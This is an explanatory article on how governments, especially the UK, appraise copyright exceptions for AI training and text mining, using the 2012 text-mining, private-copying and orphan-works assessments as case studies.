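# How governments estimate the economic effects of copyright exceptions for AI training

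## What a copyright exception for AI training is, and how governments assess one

A copyright exception for AI training lets developers copy protected works to train artificial intelligence systems without the rights holders' permission. Copyright law has long had exceptions for purposes such as quotation, news reporting and teaching. An exception for AI training usually covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images, sound or data, and lawmakers often treat AI training as one form of it. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have TDM exceptions that can cover training. The Australian government ruled one out in October 2025. The British government proposed one in December 2024 and dropped it as its preferred policy in March 2026. In the United States, courts are deciding case by case whether unlicensed training counts as fair use.

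Publishers, musicians and photographers stand to lose licence income from a copyright exception for AI training, while AI developers would avoid paying for licences. Governments hope the exception will attract new investment. Before deciding, many governments publish an impact assessment, which compares the expected costs and benefits of the policy options.

### Why training involves copying

Developers of a large model first collect material, often billions of items, much of it from the open web. In comments for the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, said it supplied 82% of the raw text behind OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers then filter out duplicates, explicit material and poor-quality items. The makers of LAION-5B, an image dataset, discarded 90% of a pool of 50 billion captioned pictures. Next, developers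 strip out menu buttons and "like" counters, which sometimes also removes the name of the author or copyright owner. Finally, they combine several datasets into one. The Pile, a collection used to train a number of language models, draws on 22 subsets, one of which, Books3, consists of full-length books. After these steps, the developers have whole works, or long passages from them, on their computers.

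During training, the computer reads those files, splits the text into small numbered units called tokens, and has the model predict missing or following tokens. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the predictions closer to the real text.

Parties disagree about whether the finished model also contains copies. Google told the Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model. Universal Music Group cited its lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, in which it and other music publishers listed 500 instances where, by their account, a request for a well-known song's lyrics produced a near-identical text. The need for a licence does not depend on this dispute, because the earlier steps already involve copying. According to *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), from the law blog HHR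 Art Law, most commenters to the Office accepted, or did not contest, that collecting and preparing the data engages the owner's right to control reproduction.

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. A journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article, and a developer may want only the statistical patterns in a million articles, which copyright does not protect either. But a computer has to copy the articles' expression to extract those patterns. Much of the case for an exception is that this copying is only a means of reaching unprotected material, while right holders reply that the resulting systems compete with the people whose work was used to build them. Making a work free to read online does not end its copyright or give developers permission to copy it.

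### Four legal designs

Copyright is also territorial. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the applicable law is normally that of the country where the copying takes place. Each of the four designs that governments compare therefore applies to copying within the country that adopts it, and a developer may be able to avoid its rules by training elsewhere.

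Under **licensing in all cases**, there is no exception for AI training, so developers need permission for every protected work they use. If an owner refuses or cannot be found, developers cannot legally use the work. Developers could avoid these rules by training in a more permissive country and selling the model at home. To prevent this, a government can make compliance with its copyright rules a condition of entering its market, though some developers may then stay out.

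**An exception for research only** lets universities and similar bodies mine works they can already lawfully read. Commercial developers still have to buy licences. Britain already has such an exception for non-commercial research. The European Union has one for scientific research and also a broader one.

That wider European rule is **an exception with rights reservation**. Anyone may mine a work for any purpose unless the right holder has opted out with a notice called a rights reservation, which must be machine-readable for online works. A common method is to put a small file on a website that specifies which automated visitors, known as crawlers, may enter. A site owner cannot always block an AI crawler without also blocking the search engine that brings in readers, and a photographer whose pictures circulate on other people's pages may have nowhere to put the notice. Developers also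 face costs, since they may have to check their datasets for new reservations before each training run.

**A broad exception** does not let right holders opt out. Singapore's covers both commercial and non-commercial analysis, provided the user has lawful access to the works. Japan's is also broad but excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the right holder. A December 2025 Indian government working paper proposed a hybrid that would let developers train on all lawfully accessed works but require them to pay a fee.

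International treaties limit these rules through the "three-step test". An exception must apply only to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests. The second and third conditions are partly economic, so a government that underestimates lost licence income may also misjudge whether its exception is lawful.

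### How an impact assessment is built

The UK government assesses policies using the Treasury's handbook, the *Green Book* (2026), and other governments follow much the same steps. An assessment starts with the problem, normally a market failure, meaning a reason why private bargaining alone will not produce a good result. The UK government's impact assessment on this subject, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists several. Anyone can copy works posted online, so their owners often go unpaid. Owners cannot see what developers have used; in one survey of artists, only 22% could tell that their work had gone into AI training, and 63% were unsure. Neither side wants to invest in common licensing standards while a court might overturn the rules. A few large developers can also weaken the bargaining position of everyone else.

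Analysts then set out the options and the counterfactual, which is what they expect to happen if the law stays as it is. They measure every cost and benefit as a difference from that forecast. The same exception can look harmless if they expect developers to train abroad and pay nobody, and expensive if they expect licensing to grow. British officials used both forecasts in 2026.

The analysts then set out the effects on each group: right holders, developers, and the businesses and people who use AI. British practice also separates direct effects from indirect ones. Under the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), an effect is likely to be direct if the measure restricts, frees or changes the cost of a business activity and the effect falls on the firms that must comply. Britain's Intellectual Property Office, in its *Summary assessment of options*, classed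 a possible fall in licence revenue as a direct cost, and better models and more AI investment as indirect benefits. The standard British measure of the burden on business counts only direct effects, so it would include the lost revenue but not the hoped-for benefits.

Where possible, analysts monetise an effect, meaning they express it in money. If they can't, they count it in some other unit, and if that isn't possible either, they describe it in words. These descriptions can decide the outcome, as they did in 2024, when the IPO monetised no effects. It rated the monetised balance "uncertain" and the described effects "positive", and on that basis rated its preferred option positive overall.

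For effects with a money value, the assessment adds up all the years in a single figure, the net present value:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. The Green Book sets r at 3.5% for the first thirty years, so £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842 today. It sets a ten-year horizon for regulations. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) breaks the rate down into 0.5% for impatience, 2% for expected growth in consumption per head, and 1% that British guidance has traditionally explained as the risk of catastrophe. Analysts must also correct for optimism bias, the habit of forecasting costs too low and benefits too high. They are supposed to base the correction on how far earlier forecasts missed, which requires someone to have compared those forecasts with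 the actual results.

Outside scrutiny is meant to catch weak evidence before ministers rely on it. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a group of eight independent experts, judges whether departments' assessments are fit for purpose, according to its *Membership* page. It does the same for post-implementation reviews, in which the government checks, some years after a law takes effect, whether the forecast effects occurred.

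### What a licence fee does to the national total

Once a work exists, any number of people can use it without using it up. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) likewise describes training data as non-rival in principle. On this view, a licence fee only keeps out users who could be let in at no cost. But people will put less time and money into making works if everyone may copy them for free. Copyright limits access to existing works to encourage the creation of new ones, and an exception shifts that balance towards access.

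How much the loss of fees would discourage creators depends partly on who had been receiving them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. In the rest, the money went to a publisher, a platform or another intermediary. A publisher that loses this income may well commission less work, but the fees are only weakly linked to an individual author's earnings.

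Licensing also has transaction costs, which are the time and money spent on finding right holders, negotiating and enforcing, on top of the fee. Buyers cannot tell by inspecting a dataset whether the permissions behind it are valid, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, so they depend on intermediaries, which adds to the expense. The IPO reasons that a licence will be agreed only if the work is worth at least the fee plus the developer's transaction costs, and the fee is more than the right holder's transaction costs. For a single photograph or blog post, transaction costs may exceed the value of the deal, so no licence is agreed. An exception removes the transaction costs of deals that would have gone ahead, and also permits some uses that would never have been licensed.

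Saving transaction costs is a gain to the country because it frees up people's working time, but a licence fee between two domestic firms is a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without changing the economy's total. The Green Book defines a transfer more narrowly, as a payment for which the payer receives nothing in return, but a licence fee does buy permission to copy. Treating the fee as a transfer is still reasonable for existing works, because that permission consumes no resources. It is less reasonable for future works, because the fee also helps pay to produce them.

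The Green Book counts effects on residents of the United Kingdom. If an exception abolishes a fee that an American developer pays to a British publisher, the assessment counts the publisher's lost export income but not the developer's saving. The IPO calls a benefit that goes to foreign owners a "leakage" from the economy. Even savings made in Britain may end up as profit abroad if they are made by a foreign company's subsidiary.

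Suppose, for example, that an exception removes £10 million a year in licence fees and £3 million a year in transaction costs. Developers had been paying £2 million of the transaction costs and right holders £1 million. All the right holders are domestic, and nobody changes their behaviour.

| Yearly effect, £ million | All developers at home | All developers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Right holders: fees lost | −10 | −10 |
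| Right holders: transaction costs saved | +1 | +1 |
| Developers: fees saved | +10 | not counted |
| Developers: transaction costs saved | +2 | not counted |
| **National total** | **+3** | **−9** |

Over ten years, discounted at 3.5%, the net present value is about £25 million with domestic developers and about minus £75 million with foreign ones. The world as a whole gains £3 million a year in both cases. If some developers are domestic and others foreign, and costs fall in proportion to fees, the country breaks even when domestic firms account for three quarters of the market. The publisher loses £9 million a year in every case, which is why the Green Book requires analysts to show transfers when they set out who gains and who loses, even where the transfers cancel out in the total.

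Britain's present position is closer to the case with foreign developers. The UK government's 2026 assessment refers to about 14 major deals reported in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company. The buyers were four AI companies, all based in the United States. British users of foreign models might recover something through lower prices, but probably not much, because the same assessment puts worldwide sales of AI training datasets at about 1% of AI investment.

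### Three assumptions that decide the result

The example assumes that a licensing market would exist without the exception. If developers would have trained abroad and paid nothing, there were no fees to lose, and every entry in the table is zero. The entries double if licensing would have doubled. No one can observe how much licensing there would have been, because the new law prevents it from happening, and existing deals are a poor guide to a market this young. In 2024 the IPO listed as an assumption that right holders' licensing revenue would not fall.

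The table also holds creative output constant. If publishers and studios respond to lower income by making less, the country loses the value of the missing works, and the lost fee is no longer just a transfer. If the developers are domestic, a loss of output worth more than £3 million a year would outweigh the gain. Publishers and studios might cut output only slightly if training fees are a small addition to their ordinary sales, but severely if they have come to depend on them.

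Lastly, the developers in the example stay where they are. Governments that favour an exception usually hope that it will lead firms to train models at home, and enough new activity could outweigh the £9 million loss. Only the extra value counts as a gain, because the engineers, buildings and electricity would otherwise have produced something elsewhere in the economy. The Green Book also tells analysts not to compare options by their effect on gross value added (GVA), the value a firm or sector produces after subtracting the goods and services it buys in, because most proposals are too small to perceptibly affect the whole economy and analysts generally cannot credibly estimate how such totals would differ between options. GVA figures are still common in the debate, and they can mislead. Britain's creative industries produced £146 billion of GVA in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from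 IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Neither figure shows how much activity a change in copyright law would move. An exception also would not change computing capacity or energy prices, which affect where firms train their models.

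## The United Kingdom's 2012 estimate for research text mining

Britain's exception for non-commercial research took effect in June 2014. The Hargreaves Review, a 2011 independent review of intellectual property law, had recommended it. Anyone with lawful access to a work, usually through a university's journal subscription, may copy it for computer analysis. Publishers cannot use a contract to forbid this, though they may control traffic on their networks to keep them secure and stable.

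The Intellectual Property Office's *Exception for copying of works for use by text and data analytics* (2012) describes gains of between about £120 million and £300 million a year and concludes that the benefits "considerably outweigh the potential costs". However, the numbers on its cover sheet are all zero. The government reissued the forecast in 2014 alongside the legislation, with a note explaining that no new evidence had led it to change the numbers.

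### What the zeros mean

The cover sheet has boxes for low, high and best estimates over ten years. Officials entered zero in each box and noted that they lacked the data to put money values on the costs or benefits. Each zero stands for an unknown amount, but it looks the same as a forecast of no effect. If officials had entered only the smaller of the two gains described in the text, at a constant yearly rate, the ten-year benefit would have been £1.0 billion to £1.3 billion at the 3.5% discount rate.

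Officials could not quantify the exception's effect on publishers, so they counted its cost to business as zero. This also mattered under the "One In, One Out" policy of the time, which required a department that imposed a net cost on business to remove an equivalent cost elsewhere.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent scrutiny body, gave the assessment a green rating, meaning fit for purpose, in its opinion *Exception for copying works for use by text and data analytics* (July 2012). It called zero net cost a reasonable judgement, but wanted a clearer account of which products and services the exception would support and how text mining could make researchers 2% more productive.

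### The reading-time estimate

Both of the assessment's illustrations come from *Value and benefits of text mining*, a 2012 study by Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges. Jisc's researchers held 17 interviews and assembled five case studies but found too little robust data to quantify the benefits, so they offered worked examples instead. One values the time academics would save by reading a computer-written summary rather than a full article.

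| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per article | 31 minutes to read the paper, less 5 to read a summary | 26 minutes |
| Value of that time | £48,000 salary ÷ 1,650 hours × 26/60 | £12.61 |
| Saving per academic per year | × 204 articles | £2,572 |
| Saving across British universities | × 144,000 academics | about £370 million |
| Part credited to the exception | × 0.83 | about £300 million |

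The arithmetic is right, but the 26-minute saving holds only if nobody reads the full article after the summary. Jisc itself pointed out that reading a summary is not the same as reading the text. If academics went on to read half the articles in full, the average saving would fall to 10.5 minutes and the £370 million to about £150 million. If they read more than 84% in full, the summaries would take more time than they saved.

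The figure of 204 articles is for scientists and comes from a study of academics in the United States. Jisc applied it to every discipline and assumed that all 144,000 academics would use the tool for everything they read. The total comes to 88 hours a year per academic, or more than 5% of their working time.

Jisc also left out the cost of producing the summaries, reasoning that a shared repository would generate them once for everybody. The exception makes such a repository difficult to build. *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers, warns them not to share copies made under the exception. Sharing a summary that repeats much of an author's wording might not be allowed either, because the exception does not permit publishing substantial extracts.

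Officials conceded that the £370 million measured what mining itself could save, not what the exception would add. To try to isolate the exception's share, they cited two University of Manchester academics, who had found that only 17% of 2.4 million abstracts in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, had licences that allowed mining. The officials then made their own assumption that the exception would open up the remaining 83% of journals.

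This applies a figure for biomedical abstracts to full articles in every subject. It also conflicts with the sentence before it, in which officials reported that abstracts were already open to mining and that the obstacle was paywalled text. By other counts in the same document, 38% of articles in a malaria sample and 49% in a wider sample had no open-access licence, which lets anyone reuse an article. Of life-science papers published in 2011, 89% needed special permission. Using these shares would give savings of about £140 million, £180 million and £330 million, respectively.

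Whatever the percentage, the larger problem is that it is unclear how much the need for permission limited text mining. Researchers could already mine the open part of the literature without asking anyone, yet Jisc found significant use only in fields such as biomedicine and chemistry, which suggests that permission was not the only obstacle. Jisc also listed the cost of adapting tools to each subject, scarce skills, and articles stored in formats that computers read badly. But mining works best on large collections, so the open part may have been too small to justify the investment. The assessment has no evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

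### The 2% estimate

The other illustration is based on an assumed 2% gain in academics' productivity, which would save each academic 33 hours a year, or 45 minutes a week over 44 working weeks. For 144,000 academics, that is about 4.75 million hours a year, worth between £123.5 million and £156.8 million at £26 to £33 an hour. These hours overlap with the reading time in the first illustration, so the two totals cannot be added.

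Jisc introduced the calculation with the words "If text mining enabled just a 2% increase in productivity". The government's version begins "If text mining exception enabled". By adding the word "exception", officials credited the whole gain from a technology to a change in the law. They did not apply their own 83% factor here. Doing so would have reduced the range to between £103 million and £130 million.

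Officials called their estimate of a 2% productivity gain "very conservative" and supported it with two studies of information technology (IT) in companies, neither of which measured text mining. One found that doubling a multinational's stock of IT was associated with a productivity gain of 4.5% to 5.35%. If that relationship held, a 2% gain would require roughly a third more IT, which a copyright exception does not provide. The other linked wider broadband use to faster productivity growth.

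The sum can be written so that the missing assumptions show:

Yearly value = academics × share who use the tools × 1,650 hours × gain among users × value of an hour

The table below applies this to 144,000 academics at £29.50 an hour, the middle of Jisc's range.

| Yearly value, £ million | 0.5% gain | 2% gain | 5% gain | 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All academics use the tools | 35 | 140 | 350 | 701 |
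| Half do | 18 | 70 | 175 | 350 |
| One in ten | 3.5 | 14 | 35 | 70 |
| One in a hundred | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 |

Jisc's evidence fits the lower rows best, because it shows large savings for a few specialists. In one small experiment, mining tools cut the time curators took to enter protein data from papers into a database by a third per record. In another study, software cut the effort of finding papers for a literature review by 75%. Gains on such tasks may be well above 10%, but the tasks take up only part of a researcher's year.

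Some of these users would also have mined open-access or licensed articles without a new law. If one academic in ten gained 2%, and half of that gain depended on the exception, the benefit would be £7 million a year, or about £58 million over ten years. That could still exceed the costs, but it is one twentieth of the government's illustrative figure.

### The cost of asking permission

The firmest numbers in the assessment come from the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research. For its example, staff at the European Bioinformatics Institute searched a public archive for articles published since 2000 with "malaria" in the title, and found 2,930. Of these, 1,112 were not open access. They had appeared in 187 journals from 75 publishers. The archive did not record who the publishers were, so a researcher would have to contact each journal. At an hour per journal, this would take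 187 hours, worth £3,399 of a new researcher's salary. Searching for any article that mentioned malaria raised the number of journals to 1,024 and the cost to £18,630, more than half a working year. (Officials miscopied the smaller cost as £3,999.)

The numbers of articles and journals are actual counts, but the hour per journal is an estimate. Wellcome called it conservative and cited the British Library, which spent 302 hours identifying 299 rights holders. A researcher who could find and approach the 75 publishers directly would need fewer hours. The figures also leave out waiting time, which varied widely. According to a log of publishers' replies kept by the University of California, Santa Cruz, the Royal Society of Medicine Press agreed within a month of a request in February 2012, while Springer, approached the same month, agreed in July 2013.

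An exception saves £3,399 only if the researcher would otherwise have made the permission requests. If the cost would have deterred the researcher, the gain is the value of a project that now goes ahead. That project must be worth less to the researcher than the cost of getting permission, but its benefit to patients or other scientists could be much larger. The gain could also be much larger where a publisher would have refused permission.

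For saved permission costs alone to reach £123.5 million a year, British researchers would have to run about 36,000 projects a year the size of the smaller malaria search. But in a 2011 survey cited by Jisc, only about half of publishers had received any mining requests from academic researchers, and those that had typically received fewer than five a year. The survey report gave two possible explanations, that the process was too complicated or that demand was lower than advocates of mining believed, and the assessment relies on the first.

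The estimate also assumes that no voluntary scheme would simplify permissions quickly enough to make the exception unnecessary. This was less certain by February 2014, when Nature's *Elsevier Opens Its Papers To Textmining* (2014) reported that the publisher Elsevier had introduced standard terms for mining, and that CrossRef, a non-profit group of publishers, would soon let researchers accept such terms with one click on publishers' sites. Easier licensing would have reduced the saving that officials could attribute to the exception, but they left the assumption unchanged when they reissued the assessment a few weeks later.

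### Lost licence fees

Publishers gave the government no figures for the fees they charged or the number of licences they sold. Prices varied even for the same publisher. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's extract from *Trouble at the text mine*, a Nature news report, describes how one academic obtained Elsevier's papers for mining for free, while a project at Wisconsin paid extra. Officials reasoned that they did not need an average fee because fees were a transfer with no net effect, since publishers would lose whatever universities saved.

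For existing articles, the fees that publishers lose and users save cancel out in the national total if both parties are British. But some of the publishers were foreign, so ending the fees paid to them would be a gain to Britain that the officials left out. In the later debate about AI, the known buyers are foreign, so ending the fees they pay to British rights holders would be a loss to Britain.

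Losing some mining fees would do little to reduce the supply of research articles, because universities, governments and charities pay for most academic research, and journals do not usually pay the authors. Jisc cited an estimate that publishing and distribution accounted for £6.4 billion of the £175 billion that the world spent each year on producing, publishing and reading research articles. It warned that economic arguments for copyright in other creative work do not apply in the same way to journals. Likewise, the 2012 treatment of fees is a poor guide to news or music, where licence income helps pay for the work itself.

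Officials listed other costs to publishers without valuing them, including extra server capacity, legal fees and a weaker incentive to build their own mining services. They expected these to be small because the exception excluded commercial research. The open-access publisher PLOS, which already allowed mining, had reported no trouble with server load.

### Use of the exception since 2014

When the exception took effect, Mounce (2014) warned in *The right to read is the right to mine* that many technical barriers remained and that nobody had settled what counted as "non-commercial". Later evidence supports both points.

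The Intellectual Property Office reviewed the mining exception, along with others such as quotation and parody, in its *Copyright exceptions (for various purposes) Post Implementation Review* (2020). Officials found that use of the mining exception was still "in its infancy". Just over two fifths of the universities that gave evidence on mining complained of technical protection measures, the software locks and access limits that publishers place on their databases. In 2012 officials had presented publishers' freedom to keep these measures as a safeguard, but had not allowed for its effect on the 83% of literature that the exception was supposed to open.

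One provider of legal databases insisted that a university use the provider's access software, which cost more than £11,000 a month for a limited number of users. Two months' access would have cost more than Wellcome's larger estimate for seeking permission, and the university declined. Another provider offered a free licence, but its terms exposed the university to substantial damages, and the researchers abandoned their project.

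Universities' evidence was more positive about use, but no more precise. In *Intellectual Property Office Call for Evidence* (2019), Morrison and Secker wrote that researchers across the sector were using the exception. They gave examples, such as a British Library project that mined sound recordings to study how musical performance had changed, but no total. In their survey of 464 academics, 62% did not know that copyright law had changed in 2014. Some of those may have used mining tools anyway, but if only the other 38% did, the government's 2% gain would be worth at most about £53 million a year.

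Morrison and Secker also described a researcher at the London School of Economics who wanted to analyse court records but ran into a website's technical locks. The case went to the government in 2016. They complained that there was no streamlined way to ask ministers to have such locks lifted. Sheffield's guidance still tells researchers to respect publishers' access keys, download limits and terms on the use of generative AI.

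Evidence on publishers' losses is equally limited. Roughly 10% to 20% of the members of a picture agencies' association reported losing revenue because of the mining, parody and quotation exceptions, but the review does not give the amounts or report mining separately.

The zeros from 2012 also affected how closely officials reviewed the exceptions. Officials added the original estimates together, counting mining as zero, and found a combined net cost to business below the £5 million threshold for a full review. The exception for archives qualified for a full review, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *2014 copyright changes*, because its assessment had forecast a benefit above £5 million. The other exceptions received a lighter review, which relied mainly on 83 written responses and did not go to the Regulatory Policy Committee.

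The review found nothing to suggest that the true impact differed from the original estimates, but there was no original estimate for text mining. The review also had no baseline, because universities had not recorded how much they mined before 2014 and had no duty to do so afterwards. Economists have since tried to work around this gap by comparing research output between countries with different copyright rules.

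## The other British copyright forecasts of 2011 to 2014 and their results

The research mining exception was part of a wider programme of copyright reform that began with the Hargreaves Review. Its author, the journalist and academic Ian Hargreaves, had about six months to examine Britain's whole intellectual property system. COI's *The Hargreaves report shows potential to boost economy* (2011), a government news release issued the day the review was published, put the possible gain at up to £7.9 billion, or 0.6% of annual GDP.

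That total was for all the recommendations together. In *Post-implementation Review*, a post on the British Copyright Council's website, Koempel counts ten, including new copyright exceptions and a Digital Copyright Exchange, an online marketplace for licences. Larger figures also circulated. In 2019 PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, attributed to Hargreaves an estimate that copyright reform alone would bring a gain of £4 billion to £26 billion. The upper figure fits the 2011 news release only if it covers several years.

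Officials then valued the copyright measures one by one, and arrived at much smaller sums.

| Measure | Forecast net benefit over ten years, £ million |
|---|---|
| Private copying | 258.67 |
| Preservation copying by libraries, archives, museums and galleries | 222.9 |
| Education | 25.75 |
| Public administration | 13.8 |
| Quotation | 3.17 |
| Licensing of orphan works | 0.03 |
| Research and private study; text and data mining; parody; EU orphan works exception | 0 |
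| Extended collective licensing | −0.09 |
| **Total** | **about 524** |

The total is about £61 million a year, less than 1% of £7.9 billion. The comparison is rough because the Review also covered the exchange, which is not in the table, and matters outside copyright. Private copying and preservation make up 92% of the total. For both, officials took the midpoint of a low and a high estimate.

The private copying figure comes from the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright Exception for Private Copying* (2012), and the preservation figure from a UK government (2014) assessment. The others come from two reviews that the office published in 2020, one of the exceptions and the other, *Management of copyright (Orphan Works and Extended Collective licensing)* (2020), of the licensing measures. Both reviews mislabel these net benefits as "Total Cost". For orphan works, the original cover sheet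 gave a total net present value of £0.03 million and a business net present value of £0.02 million, but the review lists the first as total cost and the second as net present value. The forecast cost was £2.07 million. The education figures follow the same pattern, so anyone relying on the review would mistake a £25.75 million benefit for a cost.

### The copyright exchange and collective licensing

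The exchange was supposed to make licences easier to find and buy. It was followed by the Copyright Hub, an industry-led portal meant to link existing licensing websites and databases. The Hub was still in its test phase in April 2014, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan Works* (2014). Officials thought a working Hub could make it cheaper to trace the owners of some works, but they put no money value on this and expected no benefit for unpublished archive material. Neither of the 2020 reviews assesses the Hub, so the Review's claims for the exchange remain unchecked.

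Extended collective licensing had a similar purpose. It allows a body that represents many right holders in a sector to license the works of all of them, except those who opt out. Officials forecast a net loss of £90,000 over ten years, assuming that a licensing body would apply only if a scheme were commercially viable. By 2020 they had not authorised any schemes. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books and magazines, applied and then withdrew, mainly because a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice had cast doubt on whether such schemes were legal. The agency and its members spent more than £100,000 on the application, which exceeded the forecast loss for the whole policy.

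### The private copying forecast

From 1 October 2014, people in Britain could lawfully copy music, films and books they owned for their own use, such as from a CD to a phone or to online storage. They could not make copies for friends or family. In an earlier survey that officials cited, 38% of smartphone and MP3 player owners admitted to copying bought material onto their devices in the past year, and 85% of consumers thought such copying was legal.

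Officials therefore expected little change in consumers' behaviour and looked for benefits to technology firms. They assumed the exception would help a British company win a share of a future market for copying devices or services, and used two existing products to estimate the company's profit.

| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model for the new market | Apple's iPod, sold worldwide | Digital video recorders in Britain |
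| Yearly sales at the peak | £2,564 million | 1.1 million recorders at £210 each |
| Gross margin | 40% | 56.7% |
| British firm's share | 8.6%, as for SanDisk in the US | 6.5%, as for TiVo in the US |
| Yearly gain at the peak | £88 million | about £8 million |
| Value over ten years | £470.5 million | £46.8 million |

The iPod is weak evidence that a new exception was needed, because Apple had sold it in Britain for years without one. Martin Brennan, who made a British player that copied CDs, complained to Hargreaves that Apple and Microsoft had sold such products there for a decade. The lack of an exception did hurt Brennan, because the advertising regulator required a warning that using his player infringed copyright. But the assessment describes the barriers to device makers as weak. It found stronger barriers for online storage, where right holders could refuse a licence, yet officials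 did not base their estimate on that market. They noted that 21% of British adults already had between 2 and 50 gigabytes of online storage.

The high estimate also counts worldwide sales, although a British exception legalises copying only in Britain. Officials allowed for the chance that no British firm would succeed by halving the iPod's revenue, but gave no evidence for a half rather than a tenth. (The market shares they used add up to 104%.)

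The forecast may also have counted towards the government's deregulation target. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Copyright Exception for Private Copying* (2012), an opinion on a September 2012 draft of the assessment, classed the main monetised benefits as indirect, so the measure scored no saving to business. However, the cover sheet of the published assessment shows a direct saving of £27.55 million a year.

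### Why the cost to right holders had to be zero

EU law let member states allow private copying if right holders received fair compensation or the harm to them was minimal. By 2014, 21 of the 28 member states paid compensation out of levies on blank discs, music players and similar goods. British ministers opposed a levy, which they regarded as a kind of tax on consumers. Without a levy, they could introduce an exception only if it caused right holders almost no harm.

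Officials argued that the only relevant harm was the loss of duplicate sales, and that few people would buy the same album twice rather than copy it. They also argued that sellers had already been paid for the copying through the original price. A CD that buyers can copy to a phone is worth more to them than one they cannot copy, so the record company can charge more for it or sell more copies. Officials called this "pricing-in".

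Online storage differed because some providers paid for licences. PRS for Music estimated that songwriters, composers and publishers would lose at least £40 million over five years. Officials thought this too high, because it seemed to include services that the exception would not affect, but accepted that the loss was probably above zero. They excluded the loss as a transfer between businesses, although the assessment's example of a storage provider is Dropbox, an American company.

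### The High Court's judgment

Three music organisations, the British Academy of Songwriters, Composers and Authors, the Musicians' Union and UK Music, challenged the exception in the High Court, which ruled on 19 June 2015. Mr Justice Green rejected most of their arguments, including the claim that ministers had made up their minds before consulting. He also accepted pricing-in as a reasonable theory.

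Stan Liebowitz, the economist who first proposed the theory, gave evidence against the government's use of it. He said it works only if buyers gain similar value from copying, or if sellers can charge heavy copiers more. The judge doubted this, reasoning that a shop can set a price for a lawnmower that rewards it fairly without knowing how often the customer will use it. He did not settle the economic dispute, because it was enough that other economists supported the theory.

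The government lost on one step in its reasoning. In its assessment, it concluded that sellers priced in copying "at least to some extent", and then that lost sales would be "minimal or zero", but the judge held that the evidence could not support the second conclusion. He pointed out that if higher prices made up for 60% of the harm, 40% would remain, and the law would require compensation unless that remainder was trivial. He would not have quarrelled over whether the threshold should be 95% or 97%, but officials had no estimate of how much of the harm higher prices would offset.

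Several of the items officials presented as evidence were studies they had not carried out. They had suggested a consumer survey but never commissioned one. They had also decided against comparing CD prices with download prices, or British prices with those in countries that had levies. One actual price comparison came from Apple, which in 2007 charged $1.29 for songs without copying restrictions and $0.99 for restricted ones. It dropped the difference within months. Officials replied that selling more songs at the same price would also be a form of pricing-in, but offered no sales figures to show it.

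Officials had also commissioned a price study, the Intellectual Property Office's *Private Copying* (2013), which covered music, films, books and software. According to the office's summary, the researchers collected prices for 17,272 albums, 3,515 film products and 2,071 books and e-books. Such a study depends on comparing products that allow different amounts of copying, but many of these products hardly differed. For e-books, Amazon allowed five copies and every other retailer in the sample allowed six. Officials still took the results as apparent confirmation that pricing-in was taking place.

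Film studios had also disputed the evidence that private copying was widespread. Their consultants obtained the data behind the government's consumer survey and found that only 28% of people had copied CDs or DVDs for personal use. They estimated that under 3% did the kind of copying the exception covered, and that legalising it could cut British film and television revenue by up to 15%. The judge did not decide who was right, but he objected that officials had kept using the survey and that the government's lawyer could not tell him what they had done to check the criticism.

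The judgment therefore showed only that the government had no adequate basis for ruling out harm to musicians, not that the exception had harmed them. Ministers could have gathered better evidence or introduced compensation. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge quashed the exception on 17 July, for the future only. Three days later, according to *The BASCA Aftermath* (Lambert, 2015), the Intellectual Property Office said that the government was considering its options. The exception had lasted nine and a half months, too short to test a ten-year forecast. Economists have had more data from Singapore, where a private copying rule stayed in force.

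### Orphan works

An orphan work is one whose owner cannot be found after a diligent search. Since 29 October 2014 the Intellectual Property Office has been able to license such works for use in Britain. The user pays in advance, and the office holds the fee in case the owner appears.

An early UK government assessment put the benefits to business at £77.8 million a year and the costs at £73.8 million, using the American family-history market as a guide. It assumed that archives would clear between 5% and 10% of their holdings over ten years. By 2014 officials had concluded that most of this mass digitisation would take place under a separate EU exception for museums, libraries and archives, but they did not apply the earlier estimates to it. The 2020 review lists the EU exception's expected net value as zero.

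The forecast for the British orphan works scheme was based on figures from Canada, which had licensed 12,640 orphan works between 1991 and 2009. This was taken as about 750 a year, then doubled and quadrupled to give a forecast of 1,500 to 3,000 licensed works a year, partly because Canada's scheme covers only published works. Respondents to the consultation had been cautious about how often they would use the British scheme.

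| | Forecast | October 2014 to April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Works licensed | 1,500 to 3,000 a year | 828, or about 186 a year |
| Commercial use | 49% of applications, in Canada | 16% of licences |
| Value to users | £152,700 to £318,700 a year | not measured |

Actual use was about 12% of the low forecast. The UK government's *BIT assessment on orphan works* acknowledges that the projected 1,500 works a year "has not been seen to date". Use does not seem to have picked up later. The requester in the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020), a reply to an information request, counted 1,074 applications up to August 2020, or about 185 a year.

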